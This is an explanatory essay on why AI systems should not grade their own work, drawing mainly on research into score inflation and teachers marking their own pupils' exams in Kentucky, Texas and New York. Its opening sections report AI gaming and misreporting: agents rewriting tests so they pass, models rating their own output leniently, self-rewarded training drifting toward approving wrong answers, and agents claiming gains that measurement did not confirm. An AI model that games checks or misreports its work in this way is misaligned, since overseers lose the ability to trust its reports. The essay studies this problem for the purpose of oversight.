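# Why AI systems should not grade outcomes they themselves produce

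## What it means for an AI system to grade its own outcomes

An AI system grades its own outcomes when it does a piece of work and also produces, or can alter, the measurement people use to judge that work. Many systems now do this. Coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running software over many steps, review their own changes before anyone else sees them. Some training methods have a model score its own answers and then learn from the scores. AI companies test the models they sell. Schools and the licensed professions faced the same problem long before language models existed, and much of the evidence on it comes from research on examinations.

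### Two quizzes, two results

Suppose an AI tutor teaches fractions to 100 pupils. At the end of term, the tutor writes a quiz, marks it, and reports that 90 pupils have mastered fractions. The school then gives the same pupils a second quiz, written and marked by people with no connection to the tutor, and 60 pass.

The intervention is what an agent does to bring about a result, here the teaching. The outcome is the result people care about, here what the pupils can now do with fractions. The score is the number that represents that outcome, here 90 on one quiz and 60 on the other. The grader is the person, program or model that turns the outcome into a score. On the first quiz, the tutor is both teacher and grader.

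It is easy to confuse an outcome with a report of it. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A pupil's grasp of fractions is harder to grade because no database records it. The guide sorts graders into code, models and people. Code is quick and cheap but tends to reject good work that arrives in an unexpected form. Models can handle open-ended tasks but need calibration against human graders, who set the standard but are slow and expensive.

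The remaining term is validity, the degree to which a conclusion drawn from a score is warranted. American testing specialists take their definition from *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), a handbook that three professional associations in education and psychology (AERA, APA and NCME) publish together. Shepard (2016) points out that this definition treats a score's interpretation and use as one idea. A quiz's validity therefore depends on how its scores are interpreted and used. The tutor's quiz may work well for choosing whom to teach again, since the ten pupils who failed even that quiz probably do need another lesson. It works badly for deciding whether to buy the tutor for every school in the district, because the buyer wants to know about pupils' skill with fractions in general, including the problems the quiz could have set but didn't. This wider body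 of skill is called the target of inference. Validity applies directly to AI systems too, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), though people who build AI tests have paid it limited attention.

If the outside quiz is correct, 40 pupils had not mastered fractions, and at least 30 of them passed the tutor's quiz anyway, a false-positive rate of at least 75%. The tutor may have set only the kinds of problem it had drilled, or given marks for half-right answers, and it could have done either without being dishonest. The outside quiz could also be faulty. If its problems are set in long stories, for example, it partly measures reading. But because the tutor's quiz passed 90 pupils and the outside quiz passed 60, the school now has a disagreement to investigate, which it didn't have with the tutor's result alone.

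The size of the possible error depends on how good the work was. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives a formula for models that judge answers, and it fits a quiz just as well. Let *a* be the share of pupils who have mastered the material, *f* the share of the others whom the grader wrongly passes, and *m* the share of the masters whom the grader wrongly fails. Then

score − truth = (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *m*

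With *a* at 0.6, *f* at 0.75 and *m* at zero, the overstatement is 0.4 × 0.75, or 30 points. Since *f* cannot exceed 1, the overstatement is at most 1 − *a*, which is 40 points for this class. If 95 pupils had mastered fractions, a tutor that passed everybody would have overstated the number by only five. So a lenient self-grader does the most harm where the work is weak, which is also where the school most needs accurate grades.

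### Four arrangements under one name

In foreign aid, the OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results Based Management* (2002) has separate entries for self-evaluation, internal evaluation, external evaluation and independent evaluation. In AI, the single term "self-grading" covers at least four arrangements, which differ in who the agent is and what it controls.

The simplest case is a model judging its own output. For example, a language model writes a patch for a program, and a user asks it whether the patch is correct. The model controls only the patch and its opinion of the patch, not whether the program crashes when someone later runs it. Anthropic reports in an engineering post on long-running coding agents that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a person can see that it is mediocre. Having a separate agent judge the work helped, but some leniency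 remained because the judge was still a language model evaluating a language model's work.

An agent that can alter its tests or records can influence its own grade, even though the grader may be an impartial program. The agent here is the model together with its tools and permissions. A coding agent, for example, often works in a folder that also holds the tests, and if it can write to that folder, it can rewrite them. The tutor would be in the same position if a school program marked the quiz but the tutor had the password to the gradebook. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of the automatic checkers that score models in training, lists this kind of access as a separate source of error from wrong answer keys, misread answers and faulty checkers. Removing the agent's write permission might fix the problem, but a fairer grader would not.

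A model can also supply its own reward during training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and the reward usually comes from people, an answer key or a separate program. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes an early alternative in which the model scored its own answers, trained on the resulting preferences and repeated the cycle. Later methods use the majority answer among a model's many attempts as the answer key. The system grading itself is then the whole loop of answering, scoring and updating, which determines what the next version of the model learns to do. A quirk of judgement that would do little damage in one conversation can shape thousands of updates.

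Last, a company may evaluate its own model. Its staff, who have budgets and launch dates to meet, choose which tests to run, under what settings, when to stop testing and what to publish. The model itself may have no influence on the grade. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US federal agency, considered this arrangement in *Independent Evaluations* (2024). It acknowledged that companies had access to relevant material and, at the time, more mature methods than outside evaluators. It still thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, because companies may judge themselves less strictly than outsiders would and often keep the results private.

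One product can fit all four descriptions at once, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. For example, locking the test files does not make a lenient judge stricter, and an impartial judge is of little use if the company publishes only favorable results.

### The argument in four premises

The case against letting such grades decide things runs as follows.

1. A score can rise without the outcome improving.
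2. Whoever controls both the work and the score can bring this about, by intent, by bias or by optimisation.
3. Nobody can tell from the score alone that it has happened.
4. Measurement outside the producer's control exposes or prevents it, at acceptable cost.

Therefore, self-assigned grades should not settle consequential decisions.

Scores can rise more than is warranted by the improvement in what they are meant to measure, which education researchers call score inflation. This can happen even when the grader is unbiased. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) work through the case of a system that proposes changes to itself and keeps any change that beats its best score so far. Suppose it tries 99 changes and none of them makes any difference. Because scores vary by chance, the system will accept about four of them on average. If the errors are normally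 distributed, it will also report a gain of roughly 2.5 standard deviations of the measurement error, although the true gain is zero.

Of the three routes named in the second premise, only one resembles cheating, as when an agent rewrites a failing test so that it passes. The second, bias, can occur without any intent to raise the score. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models often rate the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as their own. The third, optimisation, requires neither intent nor self-bias, because training strengthens whatever earned the reward, regardless of why it did. The premise is right to use "can" rather than "will", because random errors in a checker mostly slowed learning down in the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey. The destructive errors were those that the model could find and reproduce,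 and control over the score makes such errors easier to find.

As for the third premise, a reader can't tell from a report of 90 whether 90 pupils in a class have mastered fractions or only 60 have. Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts, with its written reasoning suppressed to keep accuracy low, until it approved 94% of its answers. About 20% of the answers were correct, which was discovered only by using an answer key the model never saw. In a pilot experiment in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent reported an improvement after every one of 54 rounds of work, but the measured gain was zero or negative in 56% of them. Because the report was always the same, it gave no information about which rounds had helped. A careful reader can often spot trouble from a suspicious jump or from the logs, but is then using evidence other than the score.

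Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, which can fail in two ways. The first is that the outside measurement may not work. Chen and colleagues require two things of an independent check: tasks that were not used in development, and a grader that does not share the systematic errors of the judge used in development. They call the degree of sharing λ, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the same judge is used in the same way. The check then misstates the true gain by λ times the growth in the development judge's bias. Fresh fractions problems marked by a second copy of the tutor would meet the first requirement but probably fail the second. Using a judge from a different manufacturer does not guarantee a low λ either. Zhou gave the trained model's wrong answers to judges from three model families, and the judges unanimously approved 55% of them.

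Outside measurement may also cost too much or be wrong. The full arrangement in Anthropic's post, with separate agents to plan, build and evaluate, cost over twenty times as much as one agent working alone, but it also attempted a far larger application, so the evaluator was not the only reason for the extra cost. Outside checkers also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Sometimes, though, a small amount of outside measurement is enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy collapsed late in training while its reward kept climbing. Supplying true answers for 1% of the training questions prevented the collapse. The fourth premise therefore has to be established separately for each setting.

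These four premises are all factual, so drawing a conclusion about what people should do requires a further assumption that a decision with serious consequences should rest on a score whose validity somebody can check. Such decisions include releasing a model, paying a supplier, moving a pupil up a year, and keeping a change that all later training will build on. The argument is limited to consequential decisions because it does not apply where the outside check would be more trouble than a wrong decision.

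### A stronger claim that does not follow

The conclusion still allows a system to check its own work sometimes. An AI tutor that marks its own practice quiz to plan tomorrow's lesson risks only one badly chosen lesson. Anthropic had its building agent assess each stage of the work before a separate evaluator tested it, and nobody had to treat that first assessment as final.

A model's judgement of its own outputs can serve as a training reward. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when a model's own majority vote can replace verification altogether. Simonds and Lopez (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, used self-judgement to improve models on number puzzles and integration problems, but they had formal verification to compare the self-assigned rewards with. A school that lets an AI tutor mark its own practice quizzes could make a similar comparison by occasionally giving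 a few pupils an outside quiz.

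## How scores rise without the learning they stand for

The first premise, that a score can rise without the outcome improving, has been tested longest in American schools. Since the 1970s, states have tied diplomas, teachers' bonuses and sanctions on schools to statewide test results, which gave many people a reason to raise scores. Students in the same states also took a federal test that hardly anyone prepared for. The two kinds of test measured much the same skills, but only the state tests had serious consequences, so researchers could compare the results.

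### A test as a weighted sample

Any test of a broad subject leaves most of the subject out. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*, proposed a way of judging score gains that starts from this fact, and Koretz and Béguin (2010) restated it in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*. The framework's unit is the performance element, a deliberately vague term for anything in a pupil's performance that affects either the score or the conclusions people draw from it. Adding fractions is one element, and skill at crossing out absurd options in a multiple-choice question is another.

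The score *S* is some function of performance on all the elements:

*S* = *F*(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ)

An element's test weight is the partial derivative of the score with respect to that element, ∂*S*/∂*p*ᵢ, which is how fast the score rises when performance on that element improves slightly and everything else stays the same. If five one-mark questions on a fifty-mark test only test long division, long division has a test weight of about a tenth.

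Each element also has an inference weight, which is its importance to the target of inference. The test itself does not show this weight, and curriculum standards indicate it only partly. Koretz and Béguin concede that inference weights are usually vague and hard to express mathematically.

Some elements are both tested and relevant, and these are usually what officials mean when they call a test "aligned" with the curriculum. Even these can count for more or less on the test than they should. In one state test, coordinate geometry counted for far more than the state's standards warranted, because the test writers often used it incidentally in algebra questions. Other elements are relevant but untested. A broad subject always has a great many of these, since a test can touch every standard in the curriculum and still leave out most of the ways a pupil might have to apply each one. The remaining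 elements are tested but irrelevant. For example, a test writer may always draw straight-line graphs that slope upwards and cross the vertical axis above zero, which helps pupils who have practised only on lines like that.

When little depends on the score, mismatched weights do modest harm. Pupils who are good at the tested parts of mathematics are mostly good at the untested parts too, so a test of some parts represents the whole reasonably well. When the stakes are high, teachers may concentrate on what the test contains. Performance on the tested parts can then improve without any improvement on the untested parts, so that the score no longer predicts how well pupils do on them.

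### Reallocation, coaching and cheating

Reallocation means moving teaching time and other resources towards the material that the test covers. It does no harm if the neglected material is unimportant. But suppose the AI tutor now teaches a mathematics course of ten topics that are equally important to the school, and the test covers five of them. Pupils begin with 50% mastery of every topic, and the tutor spends most of the year on the five tested topics.

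| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tested topic | 50% | 80% | +30 |
| Each untested topic | 50% | 40% | −10 |
| Test score | 50% | 80% | +30 |
| Mastery of all ten topics | 50% | 60% | +10 |

The pupils are better at mathematics than they were, but by 10 points, and the score has risen by 30. When the score is a simple weighted sum, as it is here, the inflation is

sum over all topics of (test weight − inference weight) × change in mastery

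Each tested topic has a test weight of 0.2 and an inference weight of 0.1. The five tested topics contribute 5 × 0.1 × 30, or 15 points of inflation, because the score counts real learning at double its proper weight. Each untested topic has a test weight of zero and an inference weight of 0.1. These topics contribute 5 × (−0.1) × (−10), or 5 points, because the score leaves out what the pupils forgot. If the untested topics had also improved by 30 points, there would have been no inflation. If they had fallen to 20%, the pupils would have made no overall progress, but the score would still have risen by 30 points.

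The pupils in this example really have mastered 80% of the tested material, and a stricter or more independent marker would have reported the same figure. The school's mistake is to use the average for five topics as an estimate for all ten.

A school's rating can also rise because teachers shift their attention from some pupils to others. Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, the federal law that made annual testing the basis for judging schools, a school's rating depended on the percentage of pupils who scored above a cut-off. Raising the score of a pupil far above or far below the cut-off did nothing for the rating. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) cites some evidence that teachers shifted their attention to pupils just below the cut-off, though other studies of achievement data did not find this pattern.

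Koretz and Béguin use "coaching" to mean teaching that concentrates on details of the test that don't matter to the conclusion drawn from its scores. Their best example is the Pythagorean theorem, which gives the longest side of a right-angled triangle from the other two. Few pupils can work out an awkward square root, so test writers tend to choose triangles whose sides are all whole numbers. A preparation book for the Massachusetts tenth-grade test advised pupils to use the "popular Pythagorean ratios", 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, and their multiples. A pupil who has memorised these sees sides of 6 and 8, writes down 10 and gets the mark. The same pupil may be unable to find the third side when the other two are 2 and 3, and may not know the theorem at all.

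Coaching can also use genuine content. The book drilled the rule that any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, on the grounds that the test often included it. Teachers can also teach to the marking scheme. "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't," one teacher told researchers.

Reallocation makes only the estimate of total mastery wrong, but coaching also makes the estimates for individual topics wrong. Suppose that 10 of the 80 points on each tested topic came from tricks like the Pythagorean one. Real mastery of those topics would be 70%, mastery of all ten would be 55%, and the inflation would be 25 points. A school worried only about reallocation could keep its results for the five tested topics and add a test of the other five. If it suspected coaching, it would have to test all ten again in an unfamiliar form.

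Cheating can raise test scores without any change in what pupils can do. A teacher may show pupils the questions beforehand, help them during the test or alter their answers afterwards.

Inflation can also get into the scale on which a test reports its results. Test makers write new questions each year and repeat some old ones, called linking items, to work out whether the new paper is harder than the last. If this year's pupils do better on the repeated questions, the difference is taken as greater proficiency under the usual statistical model. But coaching can make those questions easier without making pupils more proficient. The whole scale then shifts upwards, and Koretz and Béguin point out that nobody can tell by how much without data from outside the test. This can happen even when the statisticians are entirely independent of the schools.

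### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

These are school examples of a problem that occurs wherever people manage by numbers. Donald Campbell, a founder of programme evaluation, gave its best-known general statement in the 1970s. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator "for social decision making", the more exposed it is "to corruption pressures", and the more apt it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

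Goodhart's law comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 writing on monetary policy. He wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know the later version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

The two laws differ, though people often treat them as one. Goodhart's law is about prediction. A relationship that held while people only observed it stops holding when they base decisions on it, and this can happen without anyone behaving badly or anything getting worse. Campbell's law is about degree and harm. Under Campbell's law, the pressure grows as a measure is used more, and the activity being measured suffers. In the ten-topic example, the relationship between tested and untested topics breaks down, so the score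 overstates the gain by 20 points. The fall in the untested topics from 50% to 40% is the further harm that Campbell's law describes. If those topics had stayed at 50%, the score would still have overstated the gain by 15 points, but nobody's mathematics would have got worse.

E. F. Lindquist, a leading developer of standardised tests, warned in 1951, before Goodhart described the same problem, that continued use of a test would weaken its correlation with the later behaviour that educators really care about.

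Neither law implies that a measured gain must be false, and neither gives a rate of distortion, which has to be estimated from data. Koretz and Béguin think a system of rewards and sanctions can do a great deal of net good despite the distortions.

### Kentucky, Texas and New York

Researchers have usually estimated score inflation by comparing gains on a state's own test with gains on an audit test, a second measurement of the same target that schools have not prepared for and cannot alter. In the United States, the audit test has mostly been the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to samples of pupils. The government publishes no NAEP results for individual pupils or schools, so a teacher has little to gain from coaching for it. Researchers compare the gains in standard deviations, which measure how widely pupils' scores spread. For scale,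 third-grade reading scores in small and large classes in Tennessee differed by about 0.25 standard deviations.

Kentucky promised teachers money for improved results on its test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System, and the results improved a great deal. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, RAND, 1998) examined whether the gains were real. It is one of several studies that mostly found gains on high-stakes tests three to six times as large as those on an audit test, and in at least one case found no audit gain at all. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reported that the state's teachers credited the first gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge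 or skills.

Kentucky's later record is harder to interpret. By 1998, Kentucky was one of only three states whose fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP had risen significantly since both 1992 and 1994, and all three had built their reforms around standards and tests (Hoff and Manzo, 1999). Coaching for the state's own test is unlikely to have caused a gain on a different test. But an analysis published by NCES, the federal agency for education statistics, noted that while Kentucky's average rose 5.9 points after 1994, from 211.6 to 217.5, the share of pupils excluded from NAEP rose from 3.9% to 8.9%. The excluded pupils had disabilities or limited English, and leaving out likely low scorers raises an average.

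Texas's test scores rose so much in the 1990s that people called the gains the "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found that fourth-grade reading scores on the state's test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations between 1994 and 1998, depending on the racial group. On NAEP, the national assessment, they rose by only 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, much as they did in the rest of the country. In fourth-grade mathematics, NAEP gains between 1992 and 1996 were 0.25 to 0.43, well above the national figures, but gains on the state's test were larger still.

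The two tests also showed different trends in the gap between black and white pupils. On the state's test, the gap shrank until by 1998 it was about half the size of the gap on NAEP, where it had grown slightly. Klein and colleagues had first become curious about Texas because of a result from an earlier project. In spring 1997, a few weeks after the state's test, they gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these three tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.88. But the correlation between schools' average scores on the state's mathematics test and on the other mathematics test was 0.02. A correlation near zero between two tests of mathematics is very odd, though Klein and colleagues acknowledge that twenty schools from one part of a large state are a weak basis for general conclusions.

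The discrepancy was bigger in New York. After the state introduced a new testing programme in 2006, the average eighth-grade mathematics score on its test rose by 0.57 standard deviations in three years. The state's NAEP average rose by 0.08 over the corresponding period, about a seventh as much. The gap between black and white pupils also narrowed by roughly a quarter on the state's test but hardly changed on NAEP.

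Some of this has an innocent explanation. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* argued against the Texas study that schools teach the state's curriculum, so pupils should be expected to gain more on a test of that curriculum than on a general one. In the framework's terms, this is a dispute about the target of inference. If Texans cared only about the material on their own test, its weights would be correct and the extra gain would be real. But the state was announcing progress in reading and mathematics, and Klein and colleagues asked how different those subjects could be in Texas from the same subjects elsewhere. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, adds that matching a test to the curriculum does not protect it from inflation, because the test is still a sample and teachers can learn which parts of the curriculum it tends to draw on.

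The two versions of NAEP give a rough measure of how much gains on two tests can differ without any pressure to raise scores. Between 1990 and 2007, elementary mathematics scores rose about twice as much on the main version as on the one kept unaltered to track long-term trends, and nobody has explained the difference convincingly. The Texas reading gains, at about 2.4 times the NAEP figure for white pupils, are not far beyond that ratio, and the case for inflation there depends heavily on the racial gaps and the 20 schools. New York's ratio of seven is much harder to explain by a difference between tests.

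Ho and Polikoff conclude that holding schools accountable for test scores nevertheless often raises average achievement. They cite two studies that credit No Child Left Behind with gains of around a quarter of a standard deviation in elementary mathematics on NAEP, though an estimate from the long-term version of NAEP would probably be smaller. They also cite work on Texas high schools in the 1990s, which found that pupils at schools close to a "low performing" label were later more likely to finish college and earned more at 25. In 2011, however, the National Research Council judged that the effects on low-stakes tests were generally small and, for a number of programmes, effectively zero. Ho and Polikoff attribute the difference partly to newer studies and partly to different views of what counts as small. On either view, rising scores reflect a mix of real learning and inflation, and the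 score doesn't show the proportions.

### Stakes or lax security?

Richard Phelps, a longstanding defender of standardised testing, thinks most of this research has blamed the wrong thing. Phelps (2017), in *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies*, argues that lax security is the "necessary and sufficient condition" for score inflation. The argument goes back to John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor who discovered in 1987 that every state using nationally normed tests was reporting results above the national average. Out-of-date norms could account for part of that. But school districts had also bought these tests off the shelf, run them without outside supervision and often reused the same questions year after year. With one exception, the tests carried no legal consequences. Phelps says administrators inflated the scores anyway because good scores made them look good. University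 admission tests have high stakes, but they also have tight security and constantly changing questions, and Phelps finds no inflation in them.

Cannell's case shows that scores can rise without learning even when a test has no formal stakes. Researchers who called the tests he studied "high-stakes" defined the term so broadly that newspaper coverage was enough.

Phelps's own figures give less support to the rest of the claim. *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (Phelps, 2010) used Cannell's data to make a rough index of inflation, subtracting each state's lead on NAEP from its lead over the national midpoint. States with lax security averaged 10.6 points and states with tight security 8.9. If lax security were necessary for inflation, the figure for tight security should be near zero. States with some high-stakes testing averaged 11.4 points and states without it 8.2, a larger difference than the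 one for security, but not a statistically significant one. The figures can't settle the matter either way, because the groups are small, with only six states in the tight-security group, and the two factors overlap, since eight of the ten states that Phelps classed as tight also had high-stakes tests.

Texas is a better test of the objection, because its security was mixed. The state scored the answers itself and set new questions every year, but teachers gave the test to their own pupils in their own classrooms, which Phelps counts as lax. Some teachers may have cheated, and Klein and colleagues say they do not know what caused the discrepancy. They suspect narrow preparation, because each year's test closely resembled the last in content and format. Teachers could study the old tests, which the state released, without breaking any rule.

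The disagreement comes down to whether honest preparation for a secure test can raise scores by much. Phelps says that it can't, citing a meta-analysis in which coaching for the SAT, the main American admission test, added 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal section and 0.16 in mathematics. For comparison, the state gain exceeded the NAEP gain by 0.18 for white fourth-grade readers in Texas and by 0.49 in New York. Coaching at the SAT's rate would account for half of the Texas gap and about a third of the New York one. But a preparation course takes up a small part of a teenager's time, while a school can rearrange a whole year's teaching. The SAT studies measure only coaching, so they provide very little evidence about the effects of reallocation.

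There is also some direct evidence that familiarity makes test questions easier. Koretz and Béguin describe research on the GRE, the graduate school admission test, in which questions that copied both the mathematics and the style of others were generally easier than questions that shared only the mathematics. This can happen without anyone stealing a test paper. Phelps argues that SAT scores were not inflated, noting that their averages fell. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because inflation is a gap between scores and skill, and scores can fall while skill falls faster.

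Phelps also rejects the use of low-stakes tests as audits, because pupils with nothing to gain may not try. This is a fair objection to comparing score levels, but it could explain a difference in trends only if effort on the audit test kept declining. In New York, declining effort would have had to lower the average score by about half a standard deviation in three years, and nobody has shown a decline that large. Phelps's own index also relies on NAEP, a low-stakes test, to separate inflation from achievement.

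The objection is right only that the state comparisons measure score inflation from all causes combined, so they can't show how much came from cheating. Better security would have removed that part, but not the inflation from reallocation and coaching.

### What it takes to raise a score

The mechanisms differ in the access they need, and so does the remedy for each.

| Mechanism | What it requires | Would independent marking stop it? |
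|---|---|---|
| Reallocation | Knowing which topics recur | No |
| Coaching | Knowing the usual question styles or marking rules | No |
| Leaking questions | Seeing the actual paper in advance | No |
| Excluding weak pupils | Influence over who takes the test | No |
| Altering answers or marks | Access to the papers or the scoring | Yes, if the papers are out of the teacher's reach |

Only the last of these requires control of the scoring. A school can exclude pupils without controlling the scoring or knowing anything about the test. Where accountability did harm in Texas high schools, the researchers traced the harm to schools that had moved weak pupils into categories exempt from testing.

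This qualifies the second premise, that whoever controls both the work and the score can raise the score without improving the outcome. Reallocation and coaching can also do this without control of the score, given a good idea of what the test will contain. If the school took the marking away from its AI tutor but kept using a predictable test, the tutor could still produce the 20 points of inflation in the ten-topic example, even without seeing the test beforehand. Teachers work out what recurs from past papers, and rewarding some lessons and not others could be enough to steer a model in training towards the same material.

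A tutor that writes its own quiz can inflate scores more easily than any of the Texas teachers could. It has the exact questions in advance, and it can choose them after seeing which topics its pupils have learnt.

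## Teachers who mark their own pupils' examinations

Texas scored its own tests, so teachers there could affect the results only through their teaching or what they did on the day of the test. In New York, pupils must pass the Regents Examinations to finish high school. The state wrote the questions and the marking instructions, but teachers in each pupil's own school marked the answers. These teachers controlled both the work and the score, as in the second premise. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examined ten years of the results.

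### A jump at the pass mark

The core exams cover English, mathematics, science, US history and global history, and scores run from 0 to 100. A pupil who reached 65 in all five qualified for the standard diploma. Pupils who reached 55 could earn a lesser diploma until the state phased it out. Graders added up the marks and converted the total to a score with a chart that only they could see. Pupils therefore couldn't aim for exactly 65, but a grader could see when one more mark on an essay would raise a paper from 64 to a pass. In mathematics and science, the rules even required other teachers at the school to re-mark the written answers on any paper that scored 60 to 64, but not on papers just above 65.

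If nobody marks with the pass mark in mind, about as many pupils should score 64 as 65. On the history exam, pupils were 14 times as likely to get 65, according to Andrews (2016), in *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences*. To estimate how many scores teachers had raised, Dee and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the number of papers at each score, leaving out the scores near the pass marks. The curve then predicted how many papers there should have been at those scores. If *F* is the actual share of papers at a score and *F̂* is the predicted share, the share that teachers raised is

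½ × [sum of (*F̂* − *F*) just below the pass mark + sum of (*F* − *F̂*) at or just above it]

If teachers moved papers across the cutoff, the number of scores missing just below it should match the excess just above it, and the two were close. Across 1.6 million papers from 2004 to 2010, teachers raised about 44% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, or about 6% of all scores.

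Rechecking papers for honest mistakes is unlikely to explain the surplus, because it would also have moved some papers down and would not have stopped at the pass mark. In mathematics and science, almost all the surplus sat at exactly 55 and 65. In English, one extra essay mark was usually worth four points, enough to lift a 61 to the pass mark of 65 but a 60 only to 64. If teachers had been correcting mistakes wherever they found them, papers moving up from 60 would have partly refilled the gap at 64. That gap was, if anything, larger than the gaps at the scores below it. The state's tests for younger pupils also had important cut-offs, but the state marked those centrally, and their scores showed no jump.

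The average score hardly changed. Even if each raised paper had gained four points, the average would have risen by less than a quarter of a point. Pass rates were much more sensitive to the raised scores, and diplomas depended on passing.

The third premise, that nobody can detect inflation from the score alone, holds here for any single pupil's score of 65. Exposing the practice took a very large number of scores, and the method worked only because teachers were raising scores to reach a pass mark. If a teacher had added three marks to every paper, there would have been no jump at the pass mark to detect.

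### Two reforms

In February 2011, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exposé based on the same kind of analysis. That May, the state's Board of Regents banned schools from re-scoring papers that had just missed the pass mark. The board then ruled that from January 2013 teachers could no longer mark their own pupils' exams. New York City tried out central marking in June 2012, when 164 of the 330 high schools in the study sent papers to sites where teachers from other schools marked them. The table gives the share of near-miss scores that graders raised to 65 or just above.

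| June exams | Marking arrangement | Pilot schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | In school, with re-scoring | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | In school, no re-scoring | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | Central for pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013 | Central for all | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The fall of roughly 80% in 2011 followed both the ban and months of bad publicity, so it is hard to say how much of it the ban caused. The 2012 results are easier to interpret because every school had the same ban and the same publicity, but the practice disappeared only in the schools that sent their papers away for marking. The city did not choose these pilot schools by lottery, though their earlier exam results were similar to those of the other schools. Dee and colleagues point out that no school tried central marking without the ban, so nobody knows whether it would have been enough alone.

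England's tests at the end of primary school suggest that outside marking might not be enough to prevent inflated scores. An outside agency marked the tests, and its markers did not know where the thresholds would fall. But up to and including 2007, the agency re-checked every paper that fell three marks or fewer below a threshold, but not those just above. IZA World of Labor's *How manipulating test scores affects school accountability and student achievement* shows that the share of pupils above the top threshold in English jumped by about three percentage points in 2007, compared with the trend in neighbouring scores. In 2008, after the re-checks ended, the jump was less than one point. Checking for mistakes in only one direction will raise scores even when the markers have never met the pupils.

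### Why the teachers did it

The New York figures don't fit the idea that teachers raised scores because their schools were under pressure. Teachers raised 60% of near-miss scores in 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city systems for judging schools took effect, and 42% in 2008 to 2010, when both were in force. They raised 44.1% at schools that had missed their federal targets and 43.8% at schools that had met them. In a randomised experiment, some schools could earn up to $3,000 per staff member for better results, including Regents pass rates. Teachers at those schools raised 41.3% of near-misses, slightly less than the 44.2% at schools without the bonuses.

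Dee and colleagues conclude that the most likely motive was to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. They reach this conclusion partly by elimination, and they admit that they can't settle the question because they had no records of who marked each paper. But they do have some direct evidence. Within a school, near-miss pupils with good behaviour records were more likely to get the extra marks, so graders seem to have used what they knew about individuals. The practice was also linked to particular groups of teachers. Schools that raised many scores in one history exam usually did so in the other, which the same department would have marked, but the link between, say, history and mathematics was much weaker. Where a department's staff had completely changed, its earlier marking habits did not predict its later ones.

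If this is right, good motives do not make self-grading safe, and New York could have abolished every bonus and school rating and still had inflated scores. Teachers also did not help all pupils equally. A near-miss had about a 24% chance of becoming a pass at a school near the bottom of the range and a 56% chance at one near the top. White and Asian pupils who narrowly missed got the extra marks slightly more often than Black and Hispanic pupils who did (46.7% against 43.2%), but more Black and Hispanic pupils benefited overall because more of them scored near the pass mark.

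### Who gained and who lost

The teachers achieved some of what they presumably wanted. Dee and colleagues estimated the effect of the extra marks by comparing pupils who scored around the pass mark with pupils who scored safely above it, before and after the reforms. A raised score made a pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate. It also made the pupil about 10 points less likely to take the courses for an advanced diploma, though that estimate is only borderline statistically significant (standard error 5.1 points).

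Of every 100 pupils who would have passed with a teacher's help but now fail, the estimates imply that about 50 retake the exam, pass and graduate as they would have anyway. Another 23 never pass, but they would have failed to graduate for some other reason. Seventeen lose a diploma they would have earned with the help. The remaining ten study the material again, pass, and go on to advanced courses, mostly in mathematics, that they would have skipped with the help.

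Across the city, the practice produced about 1,000 extra graduates a year. If the pass mark for a diploma was too high, the state could have lowered it openly for everyone. Instead, the teachers lowered it for only some pupils, and colleges and employers could not tell which ones.

### Outside monitors in Italy

In 2010, INVALSI, Italy's national testing institute, tested all second- and fifth-grade pupils. Much less depended on these tests than on the New York exams, where diplomas were at stake. The results did not affect pupils' progress or teachers' pay, though many teachers expected that they eventually would. In most classes, another teacher from the school supervised the test, and that teacher and the class's own teacher copied the answers onto the sheets that went to INVALSI. In about 2,000 of roughly 30,000 classes, chosen at random, an outsider supervised the test and copied the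 answers for €200 a day.

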